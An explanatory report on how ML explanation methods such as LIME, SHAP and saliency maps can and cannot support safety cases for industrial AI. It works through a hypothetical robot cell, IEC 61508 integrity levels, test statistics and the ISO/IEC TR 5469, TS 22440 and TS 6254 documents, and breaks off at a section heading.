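# Explanation methods in the safety engineering of industrial AI

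## How functional safety works and what explanation methods produce

Functional safety is the part of a machine's or plant's safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, it includes a sensor and valve that relieve pressure in a tank before it bursts, but not the thickness of the tank wall. Explanation methods come from machine learning, where engineers build models from data and often cannot follow how a model arrives at its outputs. An explanation method gives an account of why a model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general.

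Functional safety and explanation methods meet when a factory, railway, aircraft maker or process plant wants to use a learned model where a wrong output can hurt someone. The company has to convince an assessor, the independent person or body that judges the safety evidence, and it usually has to explain the model to somebody as well. It could offer that explanation as part of its case for safety. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) tried this in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, for a hospital system that advises on taking patients off ventilators. They concluded that explanation methods have a valuable role in safety assurance but are not enough to assure safety. The open question is what an explanation adds to a safety argument and what it cannot replace.

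### A robot, a camera and a laser scanner

In a hypothetical robot cell, an industrial arm lifts castings onto pallets, and workers walk up to it about ten times an hour to clear scrap. A neural network detects people in images from an overhead camera, and the controller slows the arm when the network detects someone within three metres. A conventional laser scanner at floor level, which uses no machine learning, stops the arm if any object comes within one metre. The scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a trolley, so the factory keeps its zone small and relies on the camera system to slow the arm earlier.

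IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, breaks risk into three questions: what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. To answer them, engineers, operators and maintenance staff typically go through the system together, using a list of guide words. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), includes "none", "too late" and "too much" in its list. For the camera, these could mean a crouching worker whom the network never detects, a detection that arrives after the worker has reached the arm, and so many false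 detections that the arm keeps moving slowly until somebody switches the camera off.

A safety function is an action the system must take to reach or keep a safe state, to protect against a particular hazardous event. The camera's function is to slow the arm when a person comes within three metres, and the scanner's is to stop it. A stationary arm is a convenient safe state. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, which is one reason it would be harder to justify using the same camera model in a cockpit.

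The gap between the risk without protection and the risk that authorities, the company or society will accept determines how reliable each function has to be. IEC 61508 expresses the answer as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades. Lundteigen gives the limits:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
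| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to below $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to below $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to below $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to below $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ |

Low demand means that the function is called on less than once a year, on average. A relief valve that fails with probability 0.005 per call falls in SIL 2, and the accident it guards against happens 200 times less often than the pressure surge that would otherwise cause it. Workers enter the robot cell ten times an hour, so the camera and scanner belong in the right-hand column. Many railway signalling functions reach SIL 4, while some other industries rule it out as unrealistic. The limits come from the standard's current edition, published in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the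 likely date of the next edition. The draft of that edition's first part, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps a table of targets for each mode.

A SIL belongs to a function and only loosely to a component, so the "SIL 2 camera" in a sales brochure is shorthand. A higher SIL also brings stricter design rules for hardware, software, tools and procedures. For software, those rules matter more than the table. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical limit on software. The standard treats software failures as systematic, meaning they come from design mistakes rather than random wear.

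The two checks on the result are verification and validation, which the IET summarises as "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?" In the cell, verification would include measuring whether the arm drops to its reduced speed within the required half second of a detection. Validation would test whether the whole arrangement protects people on the factory floor, with the real lighting and workwear. A system can pass verification and fail validation if, for example, the requirement didn't account for workers kneeling.

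All of this ends up in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that came out of the University of York in the 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in England. A goal is a claim. A strategy is the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones. Adelard, which makes software for drawing these diagrams, describes the remaining symbols: a solution refers to a piece of evidence, context defines terms or operating conditions, an assumption is a proposition that the argument uses without supporting it, and a justification gives the reason for choosing a strategy. A fragment for the robot cell might run:

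- Goal: the cell is acceptably safe for the people who work in it. Context: this floor plan, two indoor shifts, trained staff.
  - Strategy: argue separately over each hazard in the hazard analysis.
    - Goal: the risk of the arm striking a worker is tolerable.
      - Goal: the scanner stops the arm before anyone reaches it. Solution: the scanner's certificate and a stopping-distance test.
      - Goal: the camera model detects people everywhere in the three-metre zone. Solution: test results on labelled images. Assumption: nobody climbs in over the fence.

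An assessor checks such a tree for weak inferences, and the last goal depends on one. Test results on labelled images support a claim about those images. Extending that claim to "everywhere in the zone", next winter and with next year's staff, requires further reason to believe that the network responds to people and not to something that happened to accompany them in the pictures. A developer who wants to include an explanation in a safety case will usually try to use it as evidence for this.

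### Why learned behaviour fits the method badly

Safety engineers once had a similar argument about software. Lundteigen recounts that protective logic ran on electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and that when programmable controllers arrived, many in the field doubted that anyone should trust them with safety. Software seemed less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, and a fault could stay hidden for years until an unusual condition triggered it. The industry responded with IEC 61508, first published in 1998, which made software acceptable by restricting how people write and check it, but those restrictions assume properties that learned models lack.

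One is a specification. For the scanner, an engineer can write down the whole rule: if a beam returns from less than one metre, cut the drive. Nobody can write such a rule for how a person appears in pixels, whether standing, kneeling, half behind a pallet or carrying a sheet of cardboard. Instead, the team collects labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs match the labels. According to Lundteigen, the specification of such a system exists only implicitly, in the training data, and is therefore vaguer.

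Conventional specifications can also be incomplete. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which does not account for a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through. But when ordinary software fails in such a case, an engineer can trace the failure to the line of code that made the decision, and from there to the requirement behind it. If the camera network misses a worker in a white coat, its weights contain no corresponding line to inspect. The miss results from an enormous number of multiplications, each of which also takes part in every correct detection. The obvious repair is to add pictures of white coats and retrain the model, but this can change its behaviour on everybody else. The IET notes that in conventional practice every change requires full re-verification and re-validation, including checks for side effects.

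The order of work also differs. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, contrast conventional development, in which engineers refine the key safety requirements at each stage from design to code to test, with machine learning, in which developers train, measure, adjust and train again. Developers make some safety decisions inside that loop. If they lower the network's detection threshold, for example, the network misses fewer people but slows the arm more often when nobody is there. Unless they write down why they chose that threshold, the assessor will find no trace of a decision that a conventional project would have debated in a requirements meeting.

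### How far testing goes

If nobody can inspect the model, the natural alternative is to test it until doubt runs out. The arithmetic is simple and discouraging. Let $p$ be the probability that the model fails on one demand, that is, on one occasion when it ought to act. If the demands are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that $p$ is at most one in 1,000, the run has to be long enough that a worse model would have survived it no more than 5% of the time:

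$$0.999^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below $10^{-3}$ takes about 3,000 demands with no failures. Ladkin gives the general rule that a bound of $10^{-x}$ requires $3 \times 10^{x}$ failure-free demands at 95% confidence and $4.6 \times 10^{x}$ at 99%. If the test plan allows one failure, showing the $10^{-3}$ bound at 95% confidence takes roughly 4,700 demands.

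Three thousand trials sounds feasible, and one failure in 1,000 is the boundary of SIL 3 for a relief valve that faces a demand every few years. For the robot, that failure rate is far too high. At ten entries an hour, one miss per 1,000 means a miss every 100 hours, which is 1,000 times the ceiling for SIL 1, the lowest grade. Supporting SIL 2 by testing alone would take three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years of round-the-clock running in one cell and three and a half years in 100 identical cells. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that an image classifier has a maximum tolerable failure rate like any other safety-critical component, and cites one failure per billion flight hours for key aircraft parts. Under Ladkin's rule, supporting that rate would take three billion failure-free hours. The IET judges it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate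 the integrity that functional safety standards require.

The calculation also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Ladkin lists three: the inputs in the test must have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, the outcome of one demand must not depend on earlier ones, and the testers must notice every failure. A video camera at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they show one worker in one light and are closer to a single demand. In the robot cell, the scanner can hide the camera's failures. If the network misses a worker who walks in, the scanner stops the arm and the log records a normal stop. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem that lets a team check how well its confidence holds up when it doubts the independence assumption, but the theorem cannot make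 up for conditions missing from the test, such as low winter sun.

Ladkin also describes a developer who had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals in a piece of software and assured assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A learned model can acquire this kind of dependence without anyone putting it there. If nearly every worker in the training pictures wore an orange vest, the network may have learned to detect vests instead of people. It would then pass 3,000 tests on workers in vests but could miss a visitor in a grey suit, and more tests of the same sort would not reveal the problem. The need to find out what the output depends on before such a failure occurs is the strongest reason for a safety engineer to take an interest in explanations.

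Many designs also base the safety case on the scanner alone, so that the camera needs no SIL. This works only if the arm can stop from full speed before a worker covers the last metre. If one metre is enough only because the camera has already slowed the arm, the safety of the cell still depends on the network, even if the diagram shows the scanner as a backup.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

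The most direct way to get an explanation is to use a model that people can read. Jia and colleagues count linear and logistic regression, decision trees and decision rules among these interpretable models, and hold that engineers should prefer one when it performs about as well as an opaque model. For example, a maintenance team might predict machine faults with a decision tree that has two tests, one on vibration and one on temperature, and an assessor could check every branch. Trees quickly become harder to read as they grow, and one with 4,000 branches is readable only in principle. Interpretable models are hardly an option for camera images, because no short rule over pixels can pick out people.

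When nobody can follow a model directly, the remaining option is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training. It may be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Either kind is a separate calculation from the model's own, and it can be wrong. Faithfulness is the term for how well an explanation matches what the model computes.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) builds a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single input. For a frame in which the network detected a person, LIME would grey out random patches a few hundred times, run the network on each altered version, and fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches were visible, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The patches with large coefficients are the explanation. The method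 assumes that a simple model can approximate the network near that frame. Anchors, a related technique, returns an if-then rule instead of coefficients, and model extraction fits one readable surrogate to the entire model.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The input features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Write $N$ for the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when the model has only the features in $S$ to go on. The share of feature $i$ is

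$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the contribution of adding feature $i$ to the features already in $S$. The fraction in front weights each contribution so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a machine-fault model has two sensors. It gives a fault probability of 0.1 with neither reading, 0.5 with vibration only, 0.2 with temperature only and 0.9 with both. Two sensors can arrive in two orders, so each contribution has a weight of one half:

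$$\phi_{\text{vibration}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.2) = 0.55$$

$$\phi_{\text{temperature}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.5) = 0.25$$

The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9, and this property is much of the method's appeal. But the shares don't show how the two readings interact. Vibration alone raises the output by 0.4 and temperature alone by 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present. The formula splits that 0.3 equally between them. A model in which vibration always added 0.55 and temperature always added 0.25 would receive the same shares, even though vibration would add 0.55 rather than 0.4 on a machine that vibrates while cool.

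In practice, a model cannot run with a sensor missing, so the software fills the gap with typical values from past data, and the choice of values affects the scores. The number of subsets doubles with each added sensor, so 20 sensors give more than a million. KernelSHAP therefore approximates the scores with a weighted regression that works for any model, while TreeSHAP computes them efficiently for models made of decision trees.

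LIME and SHAP both produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input influences an output. For an image, an attribution drawn as a heat map over the pixels is called a saliency map. The simplest version uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the "person" score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Once the network is nearly certain, however, small changes to any pixel barely affect the score, so decisive pixels can look irrelevant. This problem is called saturation. Integrated Gradients, one of several fixes, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the robot cell, a map that highlights the vest but not the head or legs would be a reason to test with people who wear no vest.

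A counterfactual describes what would have had to change for the output to be different. For the fault model, it might be that the alarm would not have sounded if vibration had been below 4 millimetres per second, which a technician can use immediately. For an image, it might be an edited frame in which the missed worker's coat is darker and the network detects him. Adversarial examples come from a similar search, but the attacker wants a change too small for people to notice. Jia and colleagues class them more as attempts to deceive a model than to interpret it.

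Some methods explain a model by selecting examples from data. Influential instances are the training pictures that most affected the trained model or one of its outputs. Prototypes are pictures that represent a whole group well. A single mislabelled photograph of a coat on a hook can be highly influential without representing any group, and it is more useful than a prototype to a developer looking for the cause of a miss.

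Concept methods try to explain a model's output in human terms instead of pixels. TCAV, the best known, starts with two sets of pictures chosen by a person, say with and without safety helmets, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them. It then measures whether moving in that direction raises the "person" score. The result applies to a whole class of images but covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. For models with a few measured inputs, a partial dependence plot gives another global view by showing how the average output changes as one input varies.

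### Who asks, and what counts as an answer

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), distinguishes explainability from transparency. Explainability means expressing the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand, while transparency means making appropriate information about a system's internal processes available to stakeholders. A supplier who hands over the camera network's weights, code and training records is being transparent, but this doesn't explain the network's results. A supplier who keeps all of that secret can still offer an explanation by putting a heat map on the operator's panel. Usage is not settled, however. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and Jia and colleagues treat explainability as one component of transparency.

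The kind of explanation that is useful depends on who needs it and when. McDermid and colleagues list many interested parties, including insurers and the courts, and sort their needs partly by whether the explanation comes before, during or after the output. A developer of the robot cell wants both global and local explanations and can spend a week on them. An assessor has to decide before the cell opens, when the outputs that matter have not yet happened, so a global explanation is very useful but explanations of a few frames are of little use. The operator has only a few seconds. If the arm slows when nobody seems to be near it, she needs to know whether the camera has detected a colleague behind the pallets or a jacket on a chair. A box drawn on the screen around the supposed person would be enough.

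An accident investigator comes last and wants to know why the network missed a particular worker at a particular moment. This requires a local explanation of the frames in question, so someone must have decided long before the accident that the cell would store them. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would only describe what the model did, not justify the threshold or the choice of training images. McDermid and colleagues argue that the people who made those decisions must answer for them.

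## What functional safety and explainability standards say

An assessor who finds a saliency map in the safety case for the robot cell has to decide how much weight to give it, and will look for a standard to help. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC publish several types of document, and not all of them set requirements. An International Standard such as IEC 61508 does. A technical specification can also set requirements, in a field where the experts are not yet ready for a full standard. A publicly available specification is similar, but a committee can issue it faster. A technical report only provides information, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

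The safety document that covers explanation most fully is TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the IEC published in January 2024. It describes how AI behaves in safety functions, which methods are available and what their limits are. Developers had little guidance before then. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

### Technology classes and usage levels

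Clause 6.2 of TR 5469 sorts AI along two axes. The technology class describes how far known methods can assure it:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards do not fully cover it, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards do not cover it, and no known methods make up the difference.

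The usage level describes where the AI sits and how much safety depends on it. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example near the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make automated decisions | A network that slows the arm, where the safety case relies on the slowdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make automated decisions | A model that reports signs of dirt on the scanner's lens |
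| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model that helps to write the scanner's stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A model that helps to write the lens diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network that slows the arm, where the scanner alone is enough |
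| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A pallet counter on a separate computer |

At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because the AI cannot interfere with the safety function. At the other levels, Class I follows existing standards, and there is no known way to make Class III acceptable. For Class II, the developer has to assemble what TR 5469 calls an "appropriate set of requirements" from established ideas about risk reduction and the methods the report surveys. AI at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, so a network that kept training on the factory floor would be acceptable only at level D.

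The IET recommends this framework in its guidance and describes the approach as a series of fallbacks. A team should apply existing standards to every part of the system that allows it. Where the standards cannot be applied, the team should identify safety principles equivalent to those behind them and justify the equivalence in the safety argument. If it cannot do this, it should keep the AI away from anything that affects safety.

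In the robot cell, the camera network's level under TR 5469 depends on whether the laser scanner alone is enough to protect workers. If it is, the camera only adds protection and the network is at level C, which covers AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. If the scanner is enough only because the camera has already slowed the arm, the network is at level A1, because it makes automated decisions within a safety function. Raising the arm's top speed could move the network from C to A1 without changing its software. Explanations and test results that satisfied the assessor at level C would then have to support a much stronger safety claim.

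Annex B of TR 5469 describes a system similar to the cell, a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to each point in the scene. Conventional software converts those distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. The annex rates the network A1 and Class II. The person-detecting network would probably also be Class II, provided the team can name methods for each property the network needs.

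Each element has its own class, and one product usually contains several elements. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are Class I because they are ordinary software, which engineers can review under IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard. The deep learning model that runs on them is more likely Class II or III. TR 5469 does not classify explanation tools. If developers used a learned surrogate model to study the camera network before release, level B1 would seem the nearest fit, since the surrogate helps to develop a network that makes automated decisions.

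### How an explanation could change the class

Explanation has its largest potential role under Clause 8.1.2. When engineers choose a model's parameters by hand, the parameters reflect knowledge that a normal safety review can examine. TR 5469 treats such a model as Class I. It treats a learned model the same way if engineers can use validated engineering knowledge to analyse and verify its parameters after training, in which case they may follow existing standards. The maintenance team's decision tree with two tests could qualify, because an engineer can explain why a bearing that vibrates above a certain level is likely to fail. Complex neural networks do not qualify, because nobody can analyse their parameters in this way.

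The same idea reappears in the clause on verification and validation, which describes two approaches to a data-driven model. One is to analyse the finished model until people can understand the behaviour they should expect from it. If they could explain that behaviour completely, the model could in theory move to Class I. The other is to judge the model indirectly, by examining the data, the training process and the tests. TR 5469 calls the analytical approach generally the more difficult one and devotes most of the clause to the indirect one. (It refers readers to clause 9.4 for more on the analytical approach, but clause 9.4 is about simulation and physical tests. The note on explainable AI is clause 9.6.)

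Moving a network to Class I would help a developer far more than any single test result, because the developer could then use the whole established method. But Class I requires a complete explanation of the network, and saliency maps for 200 frames from the cell describe only its outputs on those frames.

TR 5469 also mentions a more modest route, in which a person studies the model and writes some of what it has learned as conventional software. Suppose the maintenance team trained a large model on five years of sensor data and found that nearly all of its correct alarms followed a rise in vibration during the previous hour. The team could program that rule and certify it instead of the model. The safety case would not depend on the explanation, because engineers would verify the new software itself. The explanation would be useful only as a source of ideas, and at worst an unfaithful one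 would suggest a rule that fails its tests.

### Three stages and their acceptance criteria

For a Class II model, clause 7 offers a way to derive the missing criteria. It divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs into outputs. In the robot cell, the team collects and labels pictures, trains the network, and runs it on live frames. For each stage, the team chooses desirable properties, breaks each property into topics, finds methods for each topic, and sets criteria for accepting the results.

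One desirable property is that the network keeps working when conditions differ from those in the training pictures. For the camera, a topic under this property could be low winter sun, the method could be a test on images from December mornings, and the criterion could be a maximum rate of missed workers. An overall argument, such as a safety case, then has to show that the criteria together meet a general rule for acceptable risk, for example that risk is kept as low as reasonably practicable.

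Both worked examples in Annex B include interpretability as a property, so an explanation method could in principle have its own topics and criteria. For a car's camera network, the question is how to gain insight into the design, and the annex assigns interpretability to the output stage. For the warehouse platform, the question is whether people can understand the network's results and whether those results match what the safety requirements define, and the annex assigns interpretability to both training and output.

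Each example works out only one property in detail. The car example covers how to specify the training data, and the platform example covers how to verify the network. The verification table lists performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets, and calls for traceable requirements, test plans, independently reviewed results and qualified tools. According to the annex, the same analysis applies to the other properties, but it contains no such table for interpretability. The terminology is also inconsistent, since the platform's list of properties includes transparency, while the table that assigns the properties to stages has explainability in its place.

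A developer who wants to claim interpretability therefore has to invent the criterion. For the robot cell, it could be that most of the attribution falls within the person's outline in 95% of test frames. TR 5469 offers no basis for this or any other threshold and no evidence that a network with a higher score misses fewer workers, and an assessor would be right to ask for both.

Annex A instead starts from the techniques that IEC 61508-3 lists for software. In 19 tables, it comments on how each applies to AI, although only for Class I elements. It treats most of them as applicable. Most of the difficulties concern the model itself. Coding standards work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. Limits on module size have to be set in nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. Measures of software complexity need a new definition because neural networks typically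 have no branching statements. Formal proof is possible for parts of the code but hardly possible for a whole AI application.

The comment on tracing software requirements back to the system's safety requirements illustrates the difficulty with the goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road, since it is unclear how anyone could define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. As a partial answer, it cites existing standards for sensors that detect people. These break the task into measurable parts, for example by requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply such a requirement whether or not the software is AI.

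None of the techniques listed in Annex A of IEC 61508-3 (2010 edition) is an explanation method, so a team cannot claim credit for saliency maps as a listed technique. It could include them in a design review or a failure analysis, which are both listed, but only as an aid to that work.

### What TR 5469 lets an explanation do

Clause 8.3 recommends that developers include explainability in the general evaluation of an AI system. The considerations it lists are whether there is enough information about the system, whether the intended recipient can understand that information, whether the results are consistently correct, complete and reproducible, and whether they are adequate for the confidence that the application requires. The recipient might be a developer, a rescuer at the scene of an accident or a bystander.

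Common explanation methods have trouble answering these questions. LIME, for example, chooses its patches at random, so two runs on the same frame can highlight different areas unless the team holds the random choices constant. Doing so makes the result repeatable but not necessarily correct. A saliency map is also incomplete by design, since it shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network did with them. TR 5469 acknowledges more generally that a system can provide clear and coherent information about how it reaches its decisions that is still inaccurate or incomplete.

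The clause also says that a high level of explainability protects against unpredictable behaviour but sometimes comes with worse decisions, because keeping explanations to a reasonable size limits how much information the model can contain. The report gives no measurements of this trade-off, and experiments would have to test whether it is real. The claim could make a developer more willing to accept an opaque model. But even when a model can't be fully explained, the clause recommends a methodical, formally documented evaluation of its interpretability, with attention to the risk from wrong decisions. This record would help the team compare candidate models and analyse a failure afterwards. For readers who want a readable model, the clause points to techniques that produce smaller decision trees for experts to review.

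Scattered through the rest of the report are several jobs for explanation methods:

- Developers can use them to analyse the behaviour of a trained model, as one way to check that its results stay stable under variations that people would regard as the same case.
- They can check whether the training and test data are complete, in addition to checking the data against the specification.
- Saliency maps can help with debugging unusual cases, finding problems in the model's structure and improving the training data.
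- Investigators can use explanations after an incident, if they have the recorded inputs.

In the robot cell, the data check might begin with a map that highlights orange vests. The developers would look through the training pictures, find that few people appear without a vest, and collect more pictures of people without one. The safety case would then include the improved dataset and a new test result, which the assessor can judge without trusting the map.

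Clause 9.6 of TR 5469, the note on explainable AI, addresses whether an explanation can support the safety argument directly. TR 5469 considers it impractical to enforce sufficient explanation for every Class II system, but allows that partial methods, such as heat maps of the internal nodes that contributed to a decision, can help with verification and audits. It calls these "grey box" approaches and finds them especially useful when the system decides differently from what its developers intended. The user of such a method should consider whether the extracted meaning is consistent with the functional safety requirements.

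The clause then states that understanding the middle layers of a deep network does not by itself justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation. This limit is logical, so better heat maps would not remove it. Suppose an analysis correctly showed that the middle layers of the camera network respond to heads, arms and legs. A later layer could still discard any figure below a certain height, so the network would miss a crouching worker and the arm would not slow down.

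Partial explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, though TR 5469 leaves this implicit. A partial explanation that conflicts with a safety requirement, such as a map centred on the vest, is a reason to look for a fault, which a test can then confirm. One that agrees with the requirement leaves the unexplained part of the model as uncertain as before. The report's section on improving AI components supports this, describing explanations of opaque models as always incomplete, with a correctness that depends on the technique, the particular input and the training data. Making a network smaller makes it easier to interpret, but even a reduced network has too many parameters for anyone to trace what each contributes to meeting a requirement.

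One passage in TR 5469 brings explainability closer to the safety argument itself. Developers sometimes use two different networks for the same task, so that one can be right when the other is wrong. This helps only if the two do not fail for the same reason. TR 5469 suggests that developers who take the networks' explainability into account can argue analytically that the networks have no common cause of failure. It adds that the argument should rest on verification and validation, with simulations that demonstrate the absence of such failures. An explanation could reveal with little effort that two camera networks both rely on orange vests, but the team would still need the tests to show that the networks share no weakness.

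TR 5469 also cautions that a human supervisor may not reduce the risk enough and may even add to it. In its example, a driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road cannot understand why the automated vehicle is driving so carefully, so she takes over. If the arm in the robot cell slowed for a colleague behind the pallets, an operator could make the same mistake by assuming a false detection and switching the camera off. The missing explanation would then contribute to any resulting accident. TR 5469 suggests supporting supervisors with a tool that simulates the outcomes of different decisions, but it gives no criteria for how well an explanation has to work for the person reading it.

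All of this is expert opinion based on a literature review, with no experiment comparing safety cases with and without explanations. When the document was published in January 2024, its drafters called explainable AI a "future solution" to unpredictable model behaviour and said that solutions based on a controlled development process were more often available.

### Turning the report into requirements

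ISO and the IEC approved work on a successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in September 2023, before TR 5469 had been published. According to the IET, the new specification is meant to turn the report into preliminary requirements and is planned for publication in 2026. A joint working group brings together the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for functional safety. The specification has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples of application.

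A committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, went out to national standards bodies, and the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The German standards institute DIN gives 26 February 2025 as the start of its project for part 1, which covers the requirements. The British standards body BSI has published the proposal to begin work on part 2, the guidance. Neither the DIN nor the BSI notice lists a later stage.

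ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification on explainability from the same AI committee, was past the committee draft stage in March 2025 and was published six months later. Part 3 of TS 22440 had not passed that stage by April 2026, so its original target year looked hard to meet.

The public descriptions give little guidance on saliency maps. All three parts cover terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, and developers are to use part 1 together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product. The BSI notice says that it is difficult to validate and verify how AI reaches decisions, but neither the notice nor the ISO/IEC proposal for part 3 explicitly mentions explanation. TR 5469 covers AI that helps to design and develop safety functions, and DIN's summary of part 1 adds AI that helps to verify them. Because of this addition,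 the requirements of part 1 might also apply to an explanation tool that contains a learned model, if engineers use the tool in verification.

### A specification about explanation

ISO/IEC published TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, in September 2025. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on choosing among them. Although a technical specification can contain requirements, this one doesn't set a level of explainability that a product has to reach.

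The specification names nine kinds of stakeholder besides public authorities, including users, developers, data providers, evaluators, auditors and "AI subjects". In the robot cell, the operator would be a user and the assessor something like an evaluator or auditor. A worker clearing scrap would probably count as a subject, since the network's output affects her even if she never sees a screen. According to its table of contents, TS 6254 has about three pages on these stakeholders and their objectives and about 25 on the methods.

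The methods in TS 6254 fall into five groups: post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, architecture- and task-driven methods, data explanation, and empirical analysis. Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into the system, for instance by splitting a task into several visible steps or having the model produce a rationale along with its answer. Empirical analysis includes error analysis, special datasets for probing a model, and ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what changes. A safety engineer would call much of this testing. If the team measured how often the camera network misses people with and without vests, the work would count as an approach to explainability under TS 6254, although it involves no saliency map or surrogate model. Such evidence would also have the best chance of satisfying an assessor, because it measures the failure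 directly.

The life-cycle clause covers inception, development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and retirement. For the development, verification and validation, and deployment stages, it separates work on the explanation component itself from work on what explanation contributes to the stage. This separation is useful for a safety case because someone has to evaluate the saliency method before a developer can use its map to evaluate the camera network. A safety case that offered the map as evidence would need a supporting claim about the method's faithfulness, backed by separate test results.

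The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification, expressed in a way that people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that actually affected the system when it made a decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the information affected the system. Suppose the camera network detects a worker because of her orange vest. "The network responded to the vest" is a rationale. "There is a head, a torso and two legs in the frame" is a good justification, but it doesn't help predict whether the network will detect a visitor in a grey suit.

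A rationale and a justification both count as explanations under the draft's definition, but only the rationale helps predict failures. A justification might still help an operator check that a detection is correct. In a safety case it could be dangerous, because it would be true, easy to understand and reassuring even though the model works in some other way. A developer who cites TS 6254 should therefore state which of the two a method produces. The draft also defines behavioural accuracy as how well the decisions that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. A team can estimate this by asking engineers to read an explanation and predict what the network will do on new frames. The share they get right is a rough score for the explanation.

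The specification barely covers safety. The draft's introduction mentions it once, as a goal of developers, who can improve safety, reliability and robustness if explanations help them find and fix faults. The definitions list safety as one of many characteristics of trustworthiness. No heading in the published version mentions safety or an equivalent of a SIL that would require developers to explain a person-detecting network more thoroughly than a film recommender.

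An annex on concerns and limitations is closer to what an assessor would worry about. Its headings in the draft include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload and explanations that are too persuasive. For example, an engineer who already believes that the network recognises people may take a patch of colour near a worker's head as proof. A team that puts heat maps on an operator's panel could treat these problems as ways an explanation can fail and add them to its hazard analysis guide words.

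### Road vehicles and the IET's guidance

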